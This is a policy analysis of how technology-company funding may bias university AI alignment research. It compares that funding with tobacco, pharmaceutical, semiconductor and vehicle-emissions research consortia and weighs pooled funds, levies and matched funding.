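Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe several ways a company can influence science without fraud. One is to choose which topics it funds. Coca-Cola has funded a lot of research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but the research draws attention away from sugar. An AI developer could similarly pay for many studies of how users trick chatbots into misbehaving, and few of whether its own training makes chatbots deceptive.

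A company can also choose researchers whose honest work already suits it, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". Makers of drugs for irregular heartbeat, for example, funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective, and the money helped many of those scientists become prominent.

Suppose 20 university groups are testing whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is really doing. Ten use methods that tend to show it does, and the other ten use methods that tend to show the opposite. A developer funds eight of the first ten and two of the second ten. If each funded group publishes three papers and each unfunded group publishes one, 26 of the 40 papers will be reassuring, compared with half if the developer had funded none of the groups.

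Researchers may also hold back or soften a result that would upset their funder, especially if they need a grant renewed. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) gives an example of a funder retaliating. Imperial Tobacco stopped supporting an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped get a pharmacy chain charged with selling tobacco to a minor. Short grants, such as Mace AI's one-year fellowship at the University of Virginia, make this pressure worse. Nothing suggests that Mace has tried to influence the research, but a professor in that position has an obvious reason not to annoy the company.

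### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protected public health. They also set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 it had provided more than $130 million and supported work that led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

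Most of that money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They did pay for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

Abdalla and Abdalla argued that funding research could bring technology companies the same four benefits: a better public image, influence over universities' decisions, influence over scientists' questions, and contact with sympathetic academics. They did not claim that the companies intended any of this. The tobacco companies' motives became clear only when lawsuits exposed their internal documents, and Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents from technology companies.

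For "The Grey Hoodie Project," Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

| Faculty | Had direct company funding, among those with enough information online | Share if everyone else had none |
|---|---|---|
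| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% |

The share of AI ethics faculty with company ties rises to 32 of 33, or 97%, when the count also includes company money received as a student and any past job at one of the companies. This broader count treats an internship ten years ago the same as a current grant. It also leaves out 16 people who had not published enough information, and the share would fall to 65% if none of them had such ties. The four universities are among the richest and best known in the field, so professors elsewhere may have less company money.

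A bigger weakness is that Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Their figures show how many professors might have a conflict of interest, but not whether it affected their research. The professors who wrote about ethics were also no more likely to have direct company funding than AI professors in general. If companies were paying to win over their critics in particular, one would expect them to fund ethics researchers more often.

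### Conferences and language research

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examined the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The conference's sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside charities such as the Ford Foundation. At least nine members of its steering committee listed a technology company as their employer.

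Their main example is a paper about Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software, and let them see code that outsiders normally can't. The researchers found that it met a US guideline under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

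Pymetrics set the scope of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. The paper disclosed this and stated that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubted that the authors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit.

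They had no evidence that the result was wrong, and nobody could have audited the code without the company's cooperation. But a university that tests a developer's unreleased model could easily end up in the same position, answering a narrow question that the developer chose and lending its name to the answer.

Research on language is closer to alignment, since most alignment researchers now work on language models. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) analysed 78,187 papers and found that the share with an author at a large technology company rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. They also looked up 681 authors from the field's leading conference in 2022. Among faculty with information online, 66% had received company funding; the rate was 72% in the United States and 38% in Europe. Of the students, 74% had held a company scholarship or internship.

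Companies fund only a small part of AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, recorded the funders named in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of papers, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and was 9% in 2022. Company-funded papers may have had disproportionate influence, because 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders.

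Two-thirds of the faculty at a leading conference had taken company money, so professors were not generally turning it down on principle. Alignment researchers don't seem to be an exception, since hundreds applied to the Alignment Project even though companies were among its backers.

Refusing grants would not make academics independent of companies, because many use models that companies trained. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined 100 papers from a natural language processing conference and found that 87 used a pre-trained model. Companies had produced nearly all of these models. They cautioned that this did not prove that companies had captured the field, since mutually beneficial collaboration could look much the same.

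### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Of these, 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

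The study credited each paper to institutions according to their share of its authors, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up about a sixth of the companies' generative AI papers and an eighth of the universities'.

Strauss and colleagues used a language model to sort the safety papers into eight categories. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while the ethics and bias category was much more prominent at the universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities.

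They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to risks that appear once people are using a product. The figures in brackets below are per 1,000 papers, because the universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (15) | 9 (6) |
| Misinformation | 53 (15) | 8 (5) |
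| Finance | 36 (10) | 9 (6) |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 (8) | 24 (16) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 (4) | 6 (4) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (4) | 5 (3) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (4) | 7 (5) |
| Copyright | 3 (1) | 2 (1) |

Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies severely neglect these subjects, which appear in only 4% of company papers, but they appear in just 6% of university papers. Companies even studied factual and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, perhaps because customers complain about them. If universities neglect these subjects too, commercial incentives can't be the whole reason. Strauss and colleagues also blamed a lack of data, since outsiders rarely see how people use the companies' products.

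The study records where authors work, not who pays for their research, so none of this is evidence about the effects of funding. A Stanford professor counts as a university author even if an AI developer funds the professor's students. If such money did pull academics towards companies' interests, university and company authors would look more alike, so funding could have a large effect even if the difference between them were small. Company researchers may also choose alignment simply because they have the models and are responsible for training them. A better test would follow university groups before and after they received company money, and compare them with similar groups that received none.

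The study suggests that company money is unlikely to draw academics away from alignment as a whole, because companies themselves favour the subject. The money could still change which alignment research academics do. Delaney and colleagues found far more company papers on human feedback than on models built to misbehave, which suggests that a developer might prefer to fund work on human feedback.

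The closest evidence on how company money relates to researchers' choice of topics comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms, a pattern that would suit a company hoping to blame its users. But they were about average in research on mental health, where the companies also have a lot to lose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed researchers' interests or picked people who already shared the companies' interests.

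### A funding effect that researchers have measured

Medicine has much better evidence. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has reviewed studies that compare company-funded trials of drugs and devices with other trials. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an early version of this review, which covered 48 studies. Company-funded trials were more likely to find that a treatment worked and to conclude that it was beneficial, and less likely to find harms. The 2017 update covered 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials, and reached similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

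Researchers can make these comparisons because most trial reports declare who paid for the trial, and because trials of similar drugs are often alike enough for their results to be combined. Young and colleagues point out that even when company-funded trials are rigorous, selective publication and generous interpretation can bias the overall evidence.

A high rate of results that favour the sponsor does not by itself show that company money influenced them. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded entirely by companies and 80% of those funded partly by companies. The difference suggests an influence, but companies may pay the full cost of testing the drugs they are most confident about. The figures also offer no comparison with trials that received no company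 money.

Alignment research lacks most of what made the medical reviews possible. Many papers don't fully disclose their funding. Their results are also hard to compare. One group may measure deception in a chatbot while another proves a theorem about learning, which can't be classed as favourable or unfavourable to a company such as OpenAI. There may also be too few papers. If 80% of company-funded papers and 60% of others favoured the funder, researchers would need about 80 comparable papers of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

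The most promising place to look for funding bias is in tests of a known fault in models already on sale. For example, several groups could measure sycophancy in the same chatbot, where a low score would clearly favour its developer. Researchers could then check whether groups funded by that developer reported lower scores.

### Refusing the money or accepting it with safeguards

The main argument for leaving alignment research to independent funders is that developers have reason to prefer solutions that suit their products. A developer can easily add a filter or monitor to a model it already sells, but would lose money if researchers showed that it should delay the model or retrain it from scratch. Chesterman and Loy want universities to act as counterweights to private interests, which is harder if companies fund the universities' students.

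Abdalla and Abdalla would require anyone who studies how these companies' technologies affect society to be financially independent of the companies, but they consider company money more acceptable for work on technical problems. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Developing a better training method is a technical problem, whereas testing whether a developer's model deceives its users is closer to judging the company.

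Philanthropists already spend enough on AI safety to replace what developers give universities for alignment, but they have preferences too. Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect of everyday harms partly to a philosophy focused on unlikely catastrophes, and say Russell's centre at Berkeley helped bring that philosophy to universities. Open Philanthropy paid to launch that centre. Some philanthropists also made their fortunes in technology. Abdalla and Abdalla treat grants from Eric Schmidt's private foundation as a possible form of industry influence, and Schmidt helped pay for the Superalignment Fast Grants.

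People who favour accepting company money argue that universities would lose their influence by refusing it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who criticise technology companies, still reject an "absolute firewall" because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps their ideas reach products. This argument is strong in alignment because a safer training method prevents harm only once a developer uses it. If universities refused the money, developers would probably spend it on in-house research, where they have complete control over publication.

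They also argue that the danger mostly disappears if people independent of the company select the projects. This does work well for choosing researchers. In the example of the 20 groups, a panel that ignored which results suited the developer would on average fund five groups of each kind, and the papers would stay evenly divided. OpenAI has promised not to influence selection for the Alignment Project. But a panel can choose only among projects that fit the programme. The AI Safety Fund's panel could not have funded pure theory, because the fund pays only for studies of deployed models. A company that dislikes the results can also decline to contribute again.

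If people independent of the company choose which projects it funds, that is probably enough to protect the independence of research on theory and general methods, where a developer has little stake in the results. The case for independent funding is much stronger when researchers test a developer's own models.

Disclosure is the most common safeguard. *Nature* asks authors to declare competing interests from the past three years, *PNAS* from the past four, and *Science* from the past five. In 2022 the FAccT conference added more detailed funding statements, with optional questions about the funder's role at each stage of the research.

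Authors often fail to disclose their links to companies. In the social media study, 49% of papers had such a link, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a link. The study defined links broadly, so a past paper with a Microsoft employee counted even if the new one was about Facebook. But its search also missed many links. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records revealed only 14% of the years in which the editors had received company funding.

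Abdalla et al. and Young et al. both proposed a central register of researchers' ties to companies, which would make omissions easier to spot. Even full disclosure has limits, though, since the Pymetrics paper was open about the company's role and still served as an advertisement for the company.

Unrestricted gifts give professors more freedom once they have the money, but the company can still choose a sympathetic professor or end its support. These gifts are also especially hard to trace, because one that pays for a laboratory's students in general may not appear in any one paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list unrestricted gifts among the ties that their data could not detect.

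Publication rights protect results that a funder would rather suppress, and universities such as Stanford and Brown already insist on them. But these rights do less to protect the experiment. In a study of Facebook and the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta and published their planned analyses in advance, but the experimental designs needed Meta's approval. During the study, 63 temporary measures that Meta had introduced against harmful content reduced the amount of it on the platform. The researchers' paper did not disclose this when it was published.

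A developer could give a university a version of its model with extra safeguards that customers don't get. A contract that guaranteed only the right to publish would not prevent this. The university would also need the right to test the version on sale, and a record of any changes the developer made to it during the study.

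## Paying together: shared funds in other industries and in AI

Rival companies in some industries pay for university research together. American vehicle makers have done so since 1980, with the government paying part of the cost. Chip companies began in 1982 with only their own money, and the government joined them later. But both industries had reasons to join that AI developers mostly lack. Chip companies get licences and recruits in return, and vehicle makers faced a legal duty to study the health effects of exhaust.

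### The Semiconductor Research Corporation

In 1982, as Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips, the American chip industry's trade association set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC). This nonprofit uses money from chip companies to fund precompetitive research at universities, whose results rivals can share without losing their advantage over one another. Its members include AMD, IBM, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, according to the journalist Mark LaPedus.

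One of SRC's largest programmes, JUMP 2.0, has $331 million to spend over five years. Adam Knapp, who manages it, told Federal News Network that about 15 companies and DARPA, the US military's research agency, pay for it. Knapp would not give DARPA's share because members' contributions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what formula SRC uses.

The tax return of the SRC affiliate that runs JUMP gives a rough idea of how much governments and companies each contribute. Siviq's *Srcco*, a summary of the return, shows $52.9 million in contributions and grants for 2024. Governments supplied $27.5 million, and the other $25.4 million presumably came from the companies. The affiliate gave $46.5 million to seven universities, led by Georgia Tech with $11.9 million, and spent only about 6% of its budget on anything other than grants.

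On these figures, chip companies gave universities about $22 million through one programme in one year, roughly nine times what developers and OpenAI's nonprofit gave university alignment groups in 2024. The average company paid only about $1.7 million. If five AI developers each paid that much every year, they would more than double corporate cash for alignment from its central estimate for 2026.

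Most of the programme's recent growth has come from the government. The previous version of JUMP was expected to cost about $200 million over five years, with companies paying around 60%, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Electronics Innovation Leaps Forward Via Joint University Microelectronics Program*. The companies' share was therefore about $24 million a year, almost the same as they paid in 2024. Government money is not always dependable, though. The US government cancelled a $285 million award to a separate SRC research institute, whose spokesperson told Plant Services that it had met all its performance targets (*$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled*).

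The companies choose the research, which leaves professors with far less freedom than an unrestricted gift would. They select proposals for university centres, each with 20 to 40 separate tasks, and send their own staff to guide the work. After three years every centre has to cut a fifth of its tasks. Half of the money this frees goes to the most successful work and half to new or promising tasks.

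Members can also use the resulting inventions without paying royalties. MIT's *SRC Guidance to Faculty Considering Applying for SRC Funding* (2023) warns professors that if they fail to list an earlier invention that the project depends on, SRC and its members get a free licence to that too, which could put off investors in a start-up. SRC must see any paper, poster or set of slides 60 days before the researchers make it public, and can delay it by another 30 days to protect confidential information or file a patent. Professors also have to report every quarter.

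These terms are demanding, but they are much of the reason companies pay. Any company can read the published papers for free, but only SRC members get licences, early access to results, a say in what the universities study, and regular contact with graduate students they may want to hire. Rewarding members this way would be harder for an alignment fund, because researchers seldom patent alignment methods.

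SRC has trained thousands of graduate students, and the companies that fund it probably think it is worth the money, since they have kept paying for more than 40 years. It is less clear whether SRC has been as good for science. In the 1990s it organised its research around the industry's list of technical needs, and professors cited that list when they applied for grants. This drew academic work towards the industry's most pressing problems. The industry then found that long-term research was underfunded and, with government help, started the forerunner of JUMP to support it.

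### What rivals will and won't share

The members of a second chip consortium, SEMATECH, were reluctant to share the production techniques that gave them an edge over one another (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998, *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*). Fourteen American companies had founded it in 1987 to improve manufacturing, with $100 million a year from the government. By its second year, SEMATECH had moved to projects with its members' equipment suppliers.

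Chip makers were more willing to cooperate on the switch to larger silicon wafers, the discs on which they make chips. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier switch, and their representatives said the cost of leading had outweighed the benefit of getting the new equipment first. The next switch would cost more than $10 billion, about ten times as much as the one in the early 1980s. Thirteen companies from several countries therefore set up a joint project in 1995. Early plans had a budget of up to $100 million a year, but the companies settled on $26 million for the first 18 months, or about $2 million each.

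These rivals joined forces once going first was no longer profitable, and even then they chose a cheaper version. AI developers still gain a lot from being first with a method that makes a model more helpful, so such a method is more like SEMATECH's production techniques than its wafers. A shared fund is more likely to succeed with research that gives no company much of a head start, such as theory or ways of measuring deception.

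A shared fund might also lead its members to do less research themselves. The National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) discusses a study by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who compared chip companies' research spending as a share of sales from 1971 to 1993 and estimated that SEMATECH membership lowered it. That could be good if companies were only avoiding duplicated work, but a developer that cut its own alignment team after joining a fund might leave the field no better off.

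### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston funds research on whether air pollution harms people's health, a question its industrial sponsors might prefer to leave unanswered. In 1977 American law began to require vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had poor relations, and each side produced what Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, called "dueling, defensive science" in *The Experience of the Health Effects Institute*. Greenbaum said that the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives began looking for a better way in 1978. They launched HEI in 1980.

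The EPA provides half of the Health Effects Institute's (HEI's) core funding, and vehicle makers provide the other half. According to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), the agency awarded HEI $25 million for 2015–2020. If the industry matched that, HEI had a fairly small but steady budget of about $10 million a year.

A committee of outside scientists, rather than either sponsor, picks the projects after hearing what the sponsors and others want to know. A second committee, which had no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results. HEI's charter, quoted in an EPA grant record, commits it to giving its results to the public and to government agencies. The vehicle makers therefore get no exclusive rights in return for their funding, but they do get evidence that their regulator will accept.

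GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's auditors, found 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers contributing to the Health Effects Institute (HEI) and 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million. HEI had finished only four projects by then, so it was too early to judge the results. A better test came in 2000, when HEI published a reanalysis of two large American studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early death. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. HEI's *Energy Research Program* (2025) credits the institute's research with a prominent role in setting US air quality standards. That is HEI's own assessment, but the reanalysis suggests that the institute did not simply serve the vehicle makers.

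### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1954, American cigarette companies set up a body to fund supposedly independent research. It later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Like HEI, it gave grants to outside scientists and had a board of experts to assess proposals. But the member companies funded it, and their representatives made up much of its board of directors, according to SNAC, a directory of historical archives.

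In the 1970s and 1980s, the companies' lawyers also awarded "special project" grants to scores of scientists and organisations without going through the scientific advisory board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). They favoured scientists whose work might help defend the industry in court. Outsiders learned the details from the companies' own documents. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used some that came from an anonymous source. The companies had to close the council under their 1998 legal settlement with American states, and *Old ways, new means* examines research they later funded individually.

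An expert panel is therefore not enough if the sponsors can also make grants without it. HEI has further protection because its two main sponsors, the EPA and the vehicle makers, want different things, whereas the tobacco council's sponsors all wanted the same answer. If HEI's research began to favour one sponsor, the other would have every reason to object.

### Which conditions hold for AI

| | SRC | HEI | Tobacco council | AI Safety Fund and Alignment Project |
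|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need the companies share | Ideas and graduates for future chips | Evidence that their regulator will accept | A defence against lawsuits and regulation | Methods and tests for safer models |
| Outside pressure | Foreign competition | A legal duty to test emissions | Lawsuits and public alarm | Mostly voluntary commitments |
| Who selects projects | Member companies | Independent scientists | A board of experts, which lawyers bypassed | An industry body for the first, a government institute for the second |
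| What each company pays | A confidential amount | A share of the industry's half | Not covered by any public formula | Whatever it chooses |

AI developers train their models in similar ways, so a method for catching a deceptive model would probably interest all of them. SRC's experience suggests that a shared technical need like this can sustain a fund without any legal threat, provided that members get something extra for paying.

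SRC doesn't have a neutral party choosing its research either. Companies can reasonably choose research meant to improve their products, because they will use it. Neutral selection matters much more when the research may show that a product is dangerous, as with car exhaust and cigarettes. Alignment includes both kinds of research. A fund for better training methods could resemble SRC, but a fund for testing whether developers' models deceive people should resemble HEI.

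The Alignment Project's design is close to HEI's, since a government institute runs the selection and companies are only some of the backers. The AI Safety Fund has moved away from that design, and the developers' own industry body now runs it. There is no sign that the companies have steered its grants to suit themselves, but this structure would make it easier.

Neither fund has a contribution formula, and this may be their greatest weakness. A company can pay very little and still call itself a backer, or stop paying when the round ends. With a formula, a company about to contribute would at least know that its rivals were paying their share.

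### A third of the budget, a levy or a match

The best-known proposal for raising the money comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

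On the earlier rough figure of $8.4 billion a year for OpenAI's research and development, a third would be $2.8 billion. But the proposal doesn't require companies to give any of this money to universities. A developer could meet the target entirely with its own staff, and "safety and ethical use" is broad enough to include much of the testing it already does before a release. If 1% of OpenAI's third went to university alignment groups, they would receive $28 million, nearly eight times the central estimate for all developers in 2026.

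A law could fund university research directly by requiring each developer to pay a fixed share of its revenue into a fund run by independent scientists. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a levy of 0.1% would raise about $40 million a year from OpenAI alone. Within one country, no developer could leave the funding to its rivals. A levy on revenue would raise little from a company that trains powerful models but sells little, so a government might prefer to base the levy on spending on computing. Developers might respond by ending their voluntary grants, but those grants are now so small that universities would lose little.

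Matched funding could encourage companies to contribute without forcing them to. In the four-developer example, each company gained $1.75 million from sharing the cost of a university project, slightly less than the $2 million it would gain from doing the work in-house. If a government paid half the cost, the gain from sharing would rise to about $2.4 million, making it better than working in-house. Each company would still gain most by letting the others pay, but the government could reduce that temptation by paying its half only if all four contributed.

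Both SRC's JUMP programme and HEI combine public and company money in roughly equal amounts. For AI, a matched fund seems the most practical of the three proposals, because it needs a public budget but no new duty on companies. A levy would be more reliable if a legislature were willing to pass one.

### What current laws and commitments require

None of the main AI laws and commitments of 2025 and 2026 appears to require developers to pay for outside research. California's 2025 law on advanced AI instead requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks.

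The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 doesn't require research funding either. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page agreement with no legal force, signed by the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and by OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, although Microsoft has supported both pooled funds.

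The companies promised four layers of checks on their models: internal controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. On 3 December Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to hire their outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January 2027.

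A university group could conceivably get some of this auditing work. But auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended, and a group paid to do that would have little time to look for better ones.

The accord might still lead to a shared fund. The signatories agreed to meet to set standards, which gives them a regular chance to discuss one. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A law requiring developers to prove that their models were under control would put the companies in much the same position as vehicle makers after 1977. They might then prefer a joint institute to repeated disputes over each company's own tests.

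### Whether a shared fund would break antitrust law

Developers have some reason to be nervous about any joint project. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

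A research fund is very different from the agreement alleged in the lawsuit. When rivals agree to slow down, customers wait longer for better products and lose the benefit of competition. Companies that jointly fund university research can still each decide what to release and when, and publication makes the results available to companies that didn't pay.

American law also treats joint research fairly generously. According to Ham and colleagues, Congress relaxed the antitrust rules for research consortia in 1984, and companies had registered more than 575 of them by the end of 1995. Registered consortia can still be sued, but courts must weigh the benefits of the research against any harm to competition, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of the usual three times as much. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts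 who answered its question opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but would welcome guidance from regulators. A fund that only pays for published university research probably needs neither an exemption nor new guidance.

The danger comes from other agreements the members make. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing the controls in cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An alignment fund would run a similar risk if its members promised not to adopt a safer method before their rivals did, or used its meetings to discuss release dates.
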